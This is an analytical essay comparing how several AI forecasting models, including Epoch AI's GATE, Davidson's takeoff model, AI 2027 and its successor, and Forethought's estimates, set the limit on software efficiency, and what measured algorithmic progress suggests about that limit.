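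The expectation that future progress will match past progress is a rule of thumb that is compatible with a wide range of limits. If the present is equally likely to fall at any point in the whole course of software progress, measured in OOMs, there is a 50% chance that at least as much progress remains as has already happened, which fits the choice of 4 OOMs as a median. There is also a 25% chance that at least three times as much remains, or 12 OOMs, and a 25% chance that less than 1.3 OOMs remain. A modeller who accepted this reasoning would run GATE with limits from about 20 to 10^12 instead of relying on one default.

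### The case for a low limit

The best defence of 10^4 is that Epoch AI's March 2025 paper defines S_max as the maximum efficiency possible within the current deep learning paradigm. The brain is then much less relevant, since today's methods may be unable to match it. Epoch AI limits hardware in the same way. Its maximum for chips assumes CMOS, the technology in nearly all current processors, and is 5 OOMs above the 2025 level. A reader interested in the next ten or fifteen years could sensibly keep both technologies fixed.

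This defence has become harder to make. In the online documentation, Epoch AI still ties the hardware limit to current chip technology, but defines the software limit simply as the maximum possible efficiency of AI algorithms. Restricting the limit to deep learning is hard to reconcile with the rest of GATE, which typically uses an 80-year planning horizon and by default assumes that AI will eventually do every task. Over 80 years researchers might well replace deep learning, particularly if its progress had stalled. The ImageNet estimate, which concerns neural networks rather than brains, still comes to 10 OOMs in Epoch AI's version.

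Epoch AI also points out that many standard algorithms already have running times that provably grow as slowly as possible with the size of the problem. For example, any method that sorts n items by comparing pairs needs a number of comparisons that grows at least as fast as n log n in the worst case, and merge sort, which dates from the 1940s, achieves that rate. Better programming can still make sorting faster, but not by a factor that keeps growing with the length of the list.

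This is good evidence that software has some limit, which is how Epoch AI uses it, but weak evidence that the limit is near. The proofs apply to exactly defined problems, whereas much of the progress in AI has come from changing the calculation rather than doing the same one faster. The transformer, for example, replaced the LSTM's operations with different ones and learned more from the same amount of computation. Nobody has proved a useful lower bound on the computation needed to learn every job in the economy, and it isn't clear how anyone would state the problem precisely enough to try.

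Epoch AI recommends treating GATE's results as a qualitative description of how investment, automation and growth interact. This offers a further defence of the limit, since a cautious value in the middle of a wide range may be good enough for that purpose. However, 4 OOMs is not in the middle of a range from 2 to 12, and the difference between 4 and 12 can be qualitative. For example, it determines whether software progress could accelerate under GATE's taper if it fed directly into research.

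### The objection from the authors of *AI 2027*

Kokotajlo and Lifland consider a limit of 10,000 "far too low" and contrast it with the 10^12 in Davidson's model, but they do not propose their own figure. The contrast with Davidson adds little new evidence, because his limit probably comes from the brain comparison, which Epoch AI had already considered. They and Epoch AI disagree largely about how much weight the brain comparison deserves.

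Other parts of their forecast give the objection more support. They think AI is unlikely to be near the physical limits of learning when it takes over AI research, partly because it may still learn less efficiently than people do and because the brain itself is inefficient.

They also argue that efficiency measurements miss much of software progress, because matching a new result with an old algorithm might take vastly more extra computation than the new algorithm saves on an old result. In their chess example, Magnus Carlsen, a former world champion, could study for billions of years and still not play as well as the best programs. Epoch AI's ImageNet estimate and its past trend both measure savings at a fixed level of performance, so they could understate how much software can improve.

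This is a serious problem for GATE, which uses effective compute to predict when AI will be able to do tasks it cannot do yet. It is also a problem for Davidson's limit of 10^12, because no finite limit can describe a gain that extra computation could never match.

Epoch AI's documentation partly agrees with the critics. The upper end of its range, 10^12, equals the value that Kokotajlo and Lifland cite from Davidson's model, although Epoch AI justifies it by the brain comparison and does not present it as a reply to them. Epoch AI thanks Kokotajlo, among others, for feedback on GATE.

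An argument by Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, who both worked on GATE, would make the dispute less important. According to Kokotajlo and Lifland, Erdil and Barnett expect a burst of progress driven by automated AI research to raise software efficiency less than tenfold. They think r is probably near or below 1 after accounting for the computation and data that experiments need, and that if it starts above 1 it will soon fall below. Kokotajlo and Lifland reply that they estimate a higher r and expect it to stay well above 1.

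Erdil and Barnett's argument is about how far software would get before progress slowed, so it doesn't show that 10,000 is the right limit. If they are right, however, the limit matters much less. After a tenfold gain, GATE's taper leaves 75% of growth with a limit of 10^4 and 92% with a limit of 10^12.

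## AI 2027 and its successor model: where progress levels off

In their April 2025 takeoff forecast, Kokotajlo and Lifland set no software limit of their own, and their calculation doesn't include software efficiency. They estimate how many years human researchers would need to make each advance in software, and then how much AI would speed it up. Progress can still almost stop in this forecast, because some simulated steps take an enormous amount of research. The model that replaced it in December 2025 does track software efficiency, but its stated limit is on how good AI can become at research.

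### From superhuman coder to superintelligence

The forecast assumes that a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027 and that computation for training and experiments stays fixed from then on. It estimates when three further milestones would follow.

| Milestone | What the AI can do | Human-only years to the next milestone (median) | Progress multiplier | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder (SC) | All coding in AI research, as well as the best human coder | 4 | 5 | March 2027 (assumed) |
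| Superhuman AI researcher (SAR) | All of AI research, as well as the best human researcher | 19 | 25 | July 2027 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) | AI research, vastly better than the best human | 95 | 250 | November 2027 |
| Artificial superintelligence (ASI) | Every cognitive task, vastly better than the best human | – | 2,000 | April 2028 |

The coder and the researcher also have to work 30 times faster than the best human. The company must be able to use 5% of its computation to run 30 times as many of them as it has human researchers.

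Human-only years are the time the company's researchers would need to reach the next milestone without AI. At a constant progress multiplier of 25, 19 human-only years would take about nine months. But Kokotajlo and Lifland let the multiplier rise exponentially from its value at one milestone to its value at the next. If a step needs H human-only years and the multiplier rises from m₁ to m₂, the step takes

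H × (1/m₁ − 1/m₂) / ln(m₂/m₁) years.

This gives 0.3 years for the 19-year step and 0.16 years, or about two months, for the 95-year step. Both match the medians of the simulations.

The multipliers come from guesses and small surveys. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that a superhuman coder makes coding about 100 times faster, but researchers still have to wait for experiments and interpret the results, so the overall multiplier is only about 5. For the SAR, Kokotajlo and Lifland used three methods, which gave 417, 26 and 24, and rejected 417 as too high. The estimate of 26 starts from informal polls about how much researchers would slow down with a tenth of their computation. From these they infer that people working 30 times faster would make progress only 7 times faster, because their experiments would get no extra computation. They multiply this by 3 for having 30 times as many researchers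 and by 2.5 for making them all as good as the best, then cut the total by about half because the copies lack diversity.

The multiplier of 250 depends on a survey of eight current or former employees of OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Kokotajlo and Lifland asked how much faster research would go if everyone at the company were as good as its best researcher instead of its median one. The median answer was 6.25 times, of which a factor of 3.25 came from research taste, meaning skill at choosing experiments and learning from them. They define the SIAR as better than the best human by two such gaps between median and best, so its multiplier is roughly 10 times (3.25²) that of the SAR.

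The four-year estimate for the first step excludes a 15% chance that the superhuman coder is already a SAR. Kokotajlo and Lifland also see a 30% chance that training the missing skills would take substantially more computation, so better algorithms would have to make up the difference. This is the closest the forecast comes to using effective compute, but they estimate only how long it would take to find those algorithms, not how many OOMs the algorithms would have to save. The forecast therefore doesn't show whether the step needs more headroom than software has.

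### Diminishing returns through cumulative effort

For the two later steps, the human-only years depend on cumulative research effort. As in Davidson's model, each doubling of cumulative effort improves AI by the same factor. Kokotajlo and Lifland measure effort in years of research at the 2025 pace, and estimate that about 10 years' worth will have accumulated by the time AI can replace the company's median researcher.

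Their median for getting from there to the SAR is 5 more years, which brings the total to 15. Effort has then grown by a factor of 15/10 = 1.5, or about 0.58 doublings. The SIAR is twice as far above the SAR as the SAR is above the median researcher, so it takes twice as many doublings, or another factor of 1.5². Subtracting the effort already spent gives the length of the step:

15 × (15/10)² − 15 = 33.75 − 15 ≈ 19 years.

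The result is very sensitive to the 5-year estimate for the first stage. Kokotajlo and Lifland's 80% interval for that stage runs from 1 to 25 years. The formula gives 2.3 years at the low end and about 390 at the high end, which accounts for nearly all of the interval for this step, 2.3 to 380 years.

The formula also assumes that r, the returns to software research, stays constant. Kokotajlo and Lifland accept that r should fall over time, but expect the effect to be small over a short period. That is reasonable if software is far from its limit. If r were half as high during this step, the SIAR would take four times as many doublings as the first stage instead of twice as many. The human-only time would rise from 19 years to 61, and the actual time from under 4 months to about 11 months.

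AI 2027 allows for a falling r in the last step, from the superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) to artificial superintelligence (ASI). Extrapolating from the survey would raise the progress multiplier about 18-fold over this step, and AI 2027 reduces this to 8-fold.

### How a simulation can stall

In the median case, the last step, from the SIAR to ASI, is 1.5 times as large as the step from the SAR to the SIAR. Since the earlier step multiplied cumulative effort by 2.25, this one multiplies it by 2.25^1.5, or about 3.4, which takes 80 human-only years. The median across the simulations is 95 human-only years, with an 80% interval from 2.4 to 1,000,000.

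The interval is so wide because the size of the step is an exponent, and Kokotajlo and Lifland's 80% interval for that size runs from 0.3 to 7.5. Suppose that getting from the median researcher to the SAR takes 25 years instead of 5, and that the last step, from the SIAR to ASI, is 3 times as large as the one before it. Cumulative effort is then 35 years at the SAR and about 429 years at the SIAR, or 12.25 times as much. Getting from the SIAR to ASI takes another 429 × (12.25³ − 1), or about 790,000, human-only years.

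Even with a progress multiplier that rises from 250 to 2,000, a million human-only years of progress would take about 1,700 years. In practice, AI in such a simulation stays between the SIAR and ASI, as it would if software had reached a limit there. Unlike at a limit, more research would still help, since ten times the effort would cut the wait to a tenth.

Kokotajlo and Lifland think the upper end of the interval is probably too high, though progress could conceivably, in their view, slow dramatically before ASI if training computation didn't grow. The long tail comes from multiplying uncertain guesses about the size of each step. The share of simulations that stall is not an estimate of the probability that software is close to its limit.

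### A plateau in the progress multiplier

The *AI 2027* scenario shows the progress multiplier rising to 1,000,000 by 2035. Kokotajlo and Lifland agree that it has to level off somewhere but are very uncertain where. They put little effort into estimating this because they think the story would be much the same if the multiplier leveled off at 1,000.

Unlike a software limit, such a plateau would let software efficiency keep rising. With the multiplier stuck at 1,000, AI would still make as much progress each year as human researchers would make in a thousand years.

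The claim about 1,000 is correct for the period up to superintelligence. The table applies the formula above to the median inputs, with the multiplier held at different maximum values.

| Highest progress multiplier | Months from SAR to SIAR | Months from SIAR to ASI |
|---|---|---|
| No maximum | 3.6 | 1.9 |
| 1,000 | 3.6 | 2.0 |
| 100 | 3.9 | 11.4 |
| 25 | 9.1 | 45.6 |

A plateau at 1,000 delays superintelligence by about three days, and one at 100 by almost ten months. The forecast therefore depends much more on whether research taste can improve well beyond the human range than on whether the plateau is at 1,000 or 1,000,000.

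Kokotajlo and Lifland expect a high plateau mainly because research taste varies so much among people. Besides the gap within leading companies, they think the median researcher there is at least 3 and possibly 10 times better than the median AI researcher worldwide. They see no sign of the differences shrinking towards the top, which would be surprising if the best humans were close to a limit. This is a decent argument against a plateau just above human level, but much weaker support for a multiplier of 1,000,000. The survey asked eight people for their impressions of one gap between a median and a top researcher. If each such gap is worth a factor of 3.25, AI has to be about three gaps above the best human for a multiplier of 1,000, and nine for 1,000,000.

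They guess how far the range extends by analogy with Lindy's law, the rule of thumb that something that has lasted a long time will probably last about as long again. By their "hand-wavy version" of this rule, the best possible human researcher might be as far above today's best as today's best are above more ordinary researchers. They suggest that across a thousand or a million Earths, someone would have about ten times the research taste of anyone alive today.

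That is hard to reconcile with the lognormal distribution of research ability that the forecast uses elsewhere, where each standard deviation multiplies ability by the same factor. If the best of 1,000 researchers at a company has 3.25 times the taste of the median one, that factor is about 1.46. The best person on a thousand Earths would then be about 1 standard deviation above the best person on this one, or about 1.5 times as good. The best on a million Earths would be about 1.9 standard deviations above, or about twice as good. The spread across all of humanity may be wider than at one company, which hires selectively. But for even the best person on a million Earths to be 10 times as good, each standard deviation would have to multiply ability by about 3.4.

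Kokotajlo and Lifland also argue that AI can surpass any possible human, since developers can change a network's size, architecture and learning method, and the human brain is inefficient in several known ways. But a more efficient brain mostly provides more or faster thinking for the same computation, and they estimate that researchers who work 30 times faster make progress only 7 times faster. To reach a very high progress multiplier, AI has to choose much better experiments. They believe that experiment selection alone could improve at least 1,000-fold over the best humans, which would allow a multiplier of about 25,000 if everything else stayed at the SAR's level.

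They don't explain how experiment selection could improve that much. If one in 50 of a top researcher's experiments produced something useful, perfect selection among the same experiments would make research at most 50 times faster. Any further speedup would have to come from experiments that people wouldn't have thought of, or from learning more from each result. Such gains are possible, but differences between human researchers give little indication of their size.

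Finally, AI may make discoveries that people never could, which would make the multiplier infinite in some fields. Kokotajlo and Lifland suggest treating 1,000,000 as a kind of average that includes those fields. A true average would also be infinite, so the figure is better understood as an illustration than as an estimate of a plateau.

### Algorithmic progress after 2028

A separate timelines forecast for *AI 2027* estimated when the superhuman coder would arrive. The AI Futures Project, the organisation behind the scenario, described a flaw in that forecast when it introduced its new model in *AI Futures Model* (2025). The old forecast implicitly assumed that exponential growth in software efficiency never becomes harder to sustain, so if AI permanently doubled the pace of software research, efficiency would grow twice as fast from then on.

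Under that assumption, software efficiency has no cap before or after 2028. Slower algorithmic progress after 2028 would only make each order of magnitude of improvement take longer. The forecast was therefore more optimistic than Davidson's model, which includes diminishing returns.

AI Futures Project had not noticed the assumption when it published the forecast. Correcting it, and lowering the estimates of how much AI helps before it can do all the coding, moved the predicted arrival of the superhuman coder about two years later. Slower expected growth in computation and research staff added about another year. These changes slow the predicted progress but do not set a maximum for it.

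### Software efficiency in the AI Futures Model

The December 2025 model uses the same equations before and after AI takes over research. It starts with an automated coder, which can replace a company's entire coding staff, and continues to superintelligence. According to a reader's summary in the comments on *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, software efficiency follows a growth law of the usual form:

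growth rate of S = research taste × experiment throughput × S^(−φ)

Experiment throughput depends on coding labour and computation. Each can only partly replace the other, so throughput levels off when coding labour becomes abundant but computation stays scarce. The 90% interval for how much unlimited coding labour would speed up research runs from 2-fold to about 200-fold. This limits the pace of research rather than software efficiency, and more computation raises the limit.

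The training requirement now comes from a trend in test results rather than from the brain. METR, a research organisation, measures the length of coding tasks that AI can complete by how long they take people. AI Futures Project extrapolates this trend to the length it thinks an automated coder would need to handle, and converts the result into effective compute. One of the modellers explained in the comments on *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* that the model uses the METR trend only for this purpose, and that Cotra's biological method could have served instead. The 10^12 limit in Davidson's model probably comes from dividing the training requirement by the computation in a human lifetime, but that division would have no particular justification here.

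### A limit on research taste

Software can accelerate its own improvement because research taste grows with effective compute. In Lifland's median case, φ is 0.315 and each doubling of effective compute brings 0.248 doublings of research taste. On fixed hardware, doubling software efficiency therefore makes the next proportional gain about 24% harder but research only 19% more productive. Research taste doubles after about four doublings of software efficiency, and each doubling of taste takes 20% longer than the previous one. So progress in the median case slows even if there is no limit, unless computation or coding labour also increases.

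Lifland's inputs are uncertain, though, and in 38% of simulations each doubling is faster than the last. A model with such acceleration needs a limit to keep research taste from becoming infinite. In the AI Futures Model, the final stage ends with AI "asymptoting at the limits of intelligence".

This limit gradually slows the growth of research taste. One of the modellers, replying to the reader's summary, wrote that research taste therefore grows more slowly than an exponential, but that an exponential is a good approximation around the human range. The December post gives no value for the limit. AI Futures Project reports that the limit slows progress somewhat but usually has little effect on the time to superintelligence.

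A limit on research taste ends the acceleration in software progress but doesn't imply a maximum for software efficiency. Once taste stops improving, research continues at a steady pace on fixed hardware, and the growth law still allows slower gains, which a limit on software efficiency would end. With φ at 0.315, each OOM requires cumulative research to grow by a factor of about 2.1. If all the research done before taste stopped improving would have taken one year at the final pace, the next OOM would take 13 months, the one after that 2.2 years, and the third 4.5 years.

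Davidson and Houlden, by contrast, limit efficiency itself, at 6 to 16 OOMs above the level at which AI can automate AI research. AI Futures Project focuses on research taste because it expects taste to drive most of any acceleration. The missing value for the taste limit therefore matters more, especially since direct evidence about taste is scarce. The model assumes that a researcher at the 99.9th percentile, about 3 standard deviations above the median, has 3.7 times the median researcher's taste, and that the same factor applies to every further 3 standard deviations. The reader who summarised the model noted that someone 9 standard deviations above the median would then be about 50 times as good, and had no idea whether that was realistic. In reply, the modeller cited a survey of 12 people whose answers implied that the gain per standard deviation stays roughly constant up to the top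 of the human range, but a survey about human researchers can't show where the gains would end for AI.

Another commenter on *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* objected to treating research taste as a general ability that grows with effective compute. The commenter argued that researchers acquire taste by running experiments or learning from other people's, and that it loses value as research moves into unfamiliar territory. If so, a shortage of experiments could keep taste well below any limit set by intelligence. The model partly captures this shortage, because scarce computation reduces experiment throughput, but taste still improves with effective compute however few experiments AI has run.

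### What changed from April 2025

In the April forecast, each doubling of the progress multiplier took about 70% as long as the one before. AI Futures Project later calculated that different parts of the forecast had used r values of 2.77 and 1.56, which correspond to 64% and 78%. Only 17% of simulations in the December model accelerate at least as strongly as the April forecast. AI Futures Project attributes most of the change to a lower estimate of how quickly AI improves at research taste. The new estimate is based on how fast AI has passed through the human range on various other measures.

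The December model also lets computation grow during takeoff, which makes a stall less likely. It gives less weight than the April forecast to both very fast and very slow takeoffs, with a 38% chance that takeoff is at least as fast as the April median. With Lifland's inputs, AI goes from automated coder to superintelligence within three years in 43% of simulations. His own estimate is 60%, largely because the model leaves out the automation of hardware research, chip production and the wider economy.

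Two updates in 2026 brought forward the forecast dates for automated coding. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved by a similar amount. Minor changes to Kokotajlo's takeoff inputs also made his takeoff forecast slightly faster. Later in the year, AI Futures Project improved its modelling and shortened its timelines a little more.

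Earlier automation may make the limit on research taste more relevant, though it is not evidence about the limits of intelligence. In the December version of the model, early automation tends to go with strong acceleration, partly because the same inputs affect both. Among simulations where the superhuman coder arrives in 2027, 35% accelerate more strongly than the April forecast, about twice the share among all simulations. Kokotajlo doubts that the connection is real. He thinks takeoff could be extremely fast if automation comes late, because companies would have accumulated far more computing power by then.

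## How much room for improvement the evidence supports

Davidson's 2023 model sets the limit at 12 OOMs, and GATE sets it at 4. Two more estimates come from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. Its *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) gives about 12 OOMs, and Davidson and Houlden use a range of 6 to 16.

| Estimate | Software limit | Range | Reference date | Scope | Anchor |
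|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson's 2023 model | 10^12 | None given | 2020 (probably) | Any algorithm | Training requirement divided by the brain's computation (probably) |
| GATE | 10^4 | 50 to 10^8 in the paper, 100 to 10^12 in the documentation | Start of 2025 | Deep learning in the paper, any algorithm in the documentation | Another decade's worth of past progress |
| AI 2027 and its successor | None | – | – | – | The successor limits research taste, at an unstated value |
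| Forethought | 10^12 | 10^9 to 10^15 | A future GPT-6 | Any algorithm | The brain, plus improvements on it |
| Davidson and Houlden | 10^11 | 10^6 to 10^16 | The first AI that can automate AI research | Any algorithm | The brain, plus improvements on it |

Both Forethought estimates start from a later date than GATE does, so they would be higher if measured from GATE's starting date. Davidson and Houlden adjust for this in one variant of their model, which starts from 2025 AI. They add 3 OOMs for the progress they expect before AI can automate AI research, which gives 9 to 19 OOMs. The bottom of that range is 100,000 times GATE's default.

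### What the different start dates explain

GATE's limit is relative to 2025 software, and Davidson's is probably relative to 2020 software. Software progress over those five years explains only 0.6 to 2 of the 8 orders of magnitude between the two limits. To explain the whole gap, algorithms would have had to improve about 40-fold every year.

The difference in scope doesn't obviously explain the rest, given Epoch AI's ImageNet estimate of about 10 OOMs for neural networks alone.

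Dividing each model's training requirement by its software limit gives the least physical computation that could ever train AI to do every task. This minimum can be compared across models with different reference dates, because a later date lowers the requirement and the limit by the same factor. In Davidson's model it is 10^36 / 10^12 = 10^24 FLOP, the computation of a human brain over 30 years. In GATE it is 10^36.5 / 10^4 = 10^32.5 FLOP, 8.5 OOMs higher.

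An H100 chip does about 10^15 FLOP a second, so about 30 of them could do 10^24 FLOP in a year. GATE's minimum would take ten billion H100s running for a year. GATE can still reach full automation, because chips also improve and budgets grow.

The two training requirements can't be compared directly, because Davidson's 10^36 FLOP assumes 2020 algorithms, whereas GATE measures effective compute from 2025. In 2025 terms, Davidson's requirement is between 10^34 and 10^35.4 FLOP, so GATE's is 1 to 2.5 OOMs higher. GATE also sets a much lower limit on how efficient software can become.

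### The brain comparison with a smaller training run

The brain comparison gives 12 OOMs only because Davidson's training requirement is so high. Davidson and Houlden get a smaller gap in what they call a "very toy calculation". They assume that the first AI able to automate AI research is trained with 10^28 FLOP and does as much work per operation as a human expert. Its training would then be 10^28 / 10^24 = 10^4 times less efficient than a person's learning, a gap of 4 OOMs. They widen this to between 2 and 6 OOMs because the size of the training run and the brain's computation are both uncertain.

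A gap of 4 OOMs is consistent with Davidson's earlier 12 if software gains 8 OOMs between 2020 and the AI's arrival. The 10^36 FLOP estimate assumes training with the methods of 2020, while the 10^28 FLOP estimate assumes the methods available when the AI arrives. The 2023 figure also covers every cognitive task, not only AI research. Whether software gains 8 OOMs depends on how fast it improves. The next table assumes that the AI arrives at the start of 2028 and takes 10^28 FLOP to train.

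| Yearly improvement in software | Requirement with 2020 algorithms (FLOP) | Gain needed to match the brain, from 2020 | Gain needed to match the brain, from 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 10^31.8 | 7.8 OOMs | 5.4 OOMs |
| 6-fold | 10^34.2 | 10.2 OOMs | 6.3 OOMs |
| 10-fold | 10^36 | 12 OOMs | 7 OOMs |

On these assumptions, a modeller who treated the brain as the limit would set S_max in GATE at roughly 10^5.5 to 10^7. This is well above Epoch AI's default but well below the 10^10 to 10^12 that the comparison gives with a requirement of 10^36. If the gap to the brain were only 2 OOMs (the low end of Davidson and Houlden's range), threefold yearly progress would imply a limit of about 10^3.4, slightly below the default.

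This comparison is fairer to the brain than the one for all cognitive tasks, because it compares AI that does one occupation with a person who has learned one. But it depends on a guess about a training run that hasn't happened. Forethought's note relies on a similar guess. It assumes GPT-6 would exceed GPT-4 by as much as GPT-4 exceeded GPT-2, and so would take 10^29 FLOP to train, which is 5 OOMs more than human learning takes. If the training run took 10^27 FLOP, the gap would be 3 OOMs.

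### How far software could surpass the brain

Davidson's 2023 model probably sets its limit on software efficiency at that of the human brain. Davidson and Houlden add another 4 to 10 orders of magnitude for ways software could learn better than a person does, based on their guesses about the size of seven possible improvements.

| Possible improvement on human learning | Estimated gain |
|---|---|
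| More experience than fits into a human life | 10 to 100,000 times |
| A larger share of relevant experience | 3 to 10 times |
| Better teaching material | 3 to 300 times |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3 to 100 times |
| Combining the advantages of different people | 3 to 10 times |
| Better learning algorithms than evolution found | 3 to 30 times |
| Better coordination between copies | 3 to 10 times |

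Multiplying the low figures gives about 4 OOMs, and multiplying the high ones gives about 14. Davidson and Houlden think 14 is extremely high and that some of the gains may overlap, so they lower the top of the range to 10. They don't calculate the size of this correction.

The largest item comes from the Chinchilla scaling law for language models, under which a model should train on about 20 pieces of data per parameter. Davidson and Houlden treat the brain's 10^14 synapses as parameters and each second of life as one piece of data. Thirty years then provide about 10^9 pieces, two million times fewer than the law implies. A smaller network with more data should learn the same amount with less computation, and Tamay Besiroglu calculated a saving of 4.5 orders of magnitude.

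Taken literally, that saving means 10^19.5 FLOP would be enough to match an adult. With 20 pieces of data per parameter, each a second of experience, that much compute would train a network of about 500 million parameters, roughly four times the size of GPT-1, on the equivalent of 320 years of experience. The comparison with GPT-1 is not exact, because a second of human experience contains far more than a word of text. It is still hard to believe that such a small network could do everything an adult can. Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that the brain may follow a completely different law.

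They avoid the most extreme implications by counting the gains only "upwards". They expect better software to get much more capability from a fixed amount of computation, but they don't claim that it could get human-level ability from a tiny amount. This restriction is sensible, but effective compute doesn't include it. In a model like GATE, a software improvement of 10 OOMs reduces the computation needed for any given ability by 10 OOMs.

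Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that little evidence supports these numbers, and call the distance to the limit "a massive remaining uncertainty". They also note that the gains would be much larger than any researchers have measured. The largest they cite is a 2-OOM improvement over three years in the efficiency of training a model as good as GPT-2.

The March note takes its 4 to 10 OOMs from Davidson and Houlden's work, adds the 5-OOM gap between GPT-6 and the brain, and reports the middle of the resulting range, 12 OOMs. Davidson's 2023 model has the same limit by coincidence, so the match is no reason for extra confidence in either figure. The 2023 model's 12 OOMs cover the gap between 2020 algorithms and the brain, while more than half of the March note's 12 lie beyond the brain. Adding the 4 to 10 OOMs to the 2023 limit would raise it to between 10^16 and 10^22.

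### Recent measurements at the frontier

Measurements of past progress can rule out limits that software has already passed, but they cannot show where the limit is. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates how quickly software improves among the most capable models. Individual benchmarks are useful for only a year or two before the best models get nearly everything right, so the paper combines 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. It assigns each model a capability score and each benchmark a difficulty score, chosen to predict the actual results as closely as possible.

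They then separated the effect of computation from that of software with the equation

capability = k × ln(training FLOP) + b

where k is how much capability extra computation adds and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. To estimate k they used three generations of Meta's Llama models, because within each generation Meta trained several sizes in the same way. The average was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. Getting the same increase from computation alone would take e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6 times as much, so software improved about sixfold a year.

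The uncertainty runs from 1-fold to 50-fold a year, and most of it comes from k. The first two generations of Llama imply that software improved four- or fivefold a year, but Llama 3.1 implies twentyfold. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the Llama 3.1 figure but found no strong reason to exclude it. They also estimated ninefold progress a year among the models that achieve the most for their computation, whether or not those are the most capable.

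Anson Ho, who led that work, gave a higher personal estimate in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026). He guesses that software improves tenfold a year once post-training is included, with an 80% range from 2-fold to 50-fold. Post-training is everything developers do to a model after it has learned from its main body of text, such as teaching it to reason at length before answering. Ho doubts his number because tenfold yearly progress over the almost six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 implies a million-fold gain, yet the two models' algorithms don't look that different. He suspects that much of the gain came from better data, and from algorithms whose advantage grows with the size of the training run.

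### Why catch-up is faster

The fastest estimate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organization. For each level of capability, the team identified the models from 2023 to 2025 that had reached that level with less training computation than any before them. It then fitted a line to estimate how quickly the required computation fell. The median rate was 16-fold a year, and a subjectively weighted average was about 60-fold. For the following year, the team expected a fall of around 20-fold, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

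These are catch-up rates, which describe how quickly the computation needed to match a result another developer has already achieved falls. A frontier rate describes how quickly the leading developers get more from the computation they have. The difference matters because of distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one, called the teacher. DistilBERT, an early example that Epoch AI describes, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the training computation, but the usual accounting leaves out the computation used to train the teacher.

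Suppose a company trains the world's best model with 10^26 FLOP, and a year later a rival matches it with a sixteenth of that by learning from its answers, a 16-fold catch-up rate. The company can't make its next 10^26 FLOP worth 16 times as much in the same way, because there is no better model to learn from. Newer models may also match older ones with less training compute partly because developers have tuned them to the benchmarks, or because they do more computation when answering.

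Davidson's model and GATE use software efficiency to predict when AI will do things it cannot do yet, so the frontier rate is the right one for testing their limits. It is harder to measure than the catch-up rate, which researchers can estimate from just a list of models, dates and training runs. To estimate the frontier rate, they must also assume how much extra computation would have achieved, as Ho and colleagues do with k. The estimates also share data and people, since MIRI used Epoch AI's figures for training computation and Ho worked on several of the other estimates. Their rough agreement on a several-fold improvement in software each year is therefore weaker evidence than it appears.

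### Gains that depend on scale

All these rates rest on the assumption that an algorithmic improvement is equally valuable at every size of training run. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by training small language models with old and new methods. Most of the changes made to transformers after 2017 saved the same modest proportion of computation at every size tested. But the transformer's advantage over the older LSTM grew with scale, from about 8-fold at one level of performance to 29-fold at a higher one.

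Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated to the training runs of 2023 and calculated a total efficiency gain of about 3,360-fold since 2012, or 2.1-fold a year. Switching from LSTMs to transformers accounts for a factor of 352, a better balance between model size and training data for 3.7, and everything else for 2.6. Both the switch to transformers and the better balance are worth more at large scale. For a training run of 10^16 FLOP, the total gain might be only 20-fold.

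This weakens Epoch AI's argument for GATE's limit, that software would repeat the past decade's gain. If most of that gain came from using one invention at increasing scale, repeating it would probably take another invention of the same kind and continued growth in computation. The past gain also depends on the size of the training run, at about 1.3 OOMs for a small run and 3.5 for a large one, so there would be no single figure to repeat. If the transformer's advantage kept growing with scale, the figure would be higher still for a run as large as GATE's training requirement.

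Gundlach and colleagues' findings have a more pessimistic implication for Davidson and Houlden, whose simulation holds computation fixed after AI automates research. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* explains that, if the findings are right, measured progress would have been much smaller without the growth in computation. Davidson and Houlden reduce r, the returns to software research, because researchers would no longer have new scales of hardware to explore, but they don't make the same adjustment to the 6 to 16 orders of magnitude of headroom.

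Gundlach and colleagues ran only small experiments, however. Their largest transformer had 29 million parameters, and they extrapolated from training runs of less than about 10^18 FLOP to 10^22 FLOP. Small errors in the measured trend for LSTMs would change their totals considerably. They also left out improvements in data, reasoning and reinforcement learning, where models practise tasks and learn from the results.

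Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, from September 2026, compares the gains from better data with those from better training recipes. Patel and Han chose a published recipe and a public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained models on combinations of the two with up to 10^19 FLOP. On a set of fairly easy benchmarks, switching from the oldest text to the newest helped as much as using 12 times the computation, and switching from the oldest recipe to the newest helped as much as using 3.7 times. Together, newer text and recipes improved efficiency 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold in six years.

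Patel and Han suspect that they missed gains that appear only at larger scale, but gains from better data could shrink as models grow. Small models have little capacity to waste on bad text, whereas large ones may do better with a bigger, less selective collection. Most newer collections are also better selections from the same web pages, and there is a limit to how much developers can gain by filtering a fixed stock of text. Synthetic data, which Patel and Han did not test, might remove that limit.

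In both sets of experiments, the improvements gained less together than their separate effects would predict. Patel and Han's separate gains multiply to 44-fold, but the combined gain was 15-fold. Gundlach and colleagues measured 7.9-fold where multiplication predicted 21.7-fold. In OOMs, the combined gains were only about 70% of the sum of the separate ones. If the same were true of the seven improvements on the brain in Davidson and Houlden's estimates for Forethought, their range of 4 to 14 OOMs would become about 3 to 10. Their cut at the top therefore looks reasonable, but they should probably have lowered the bottom as well.

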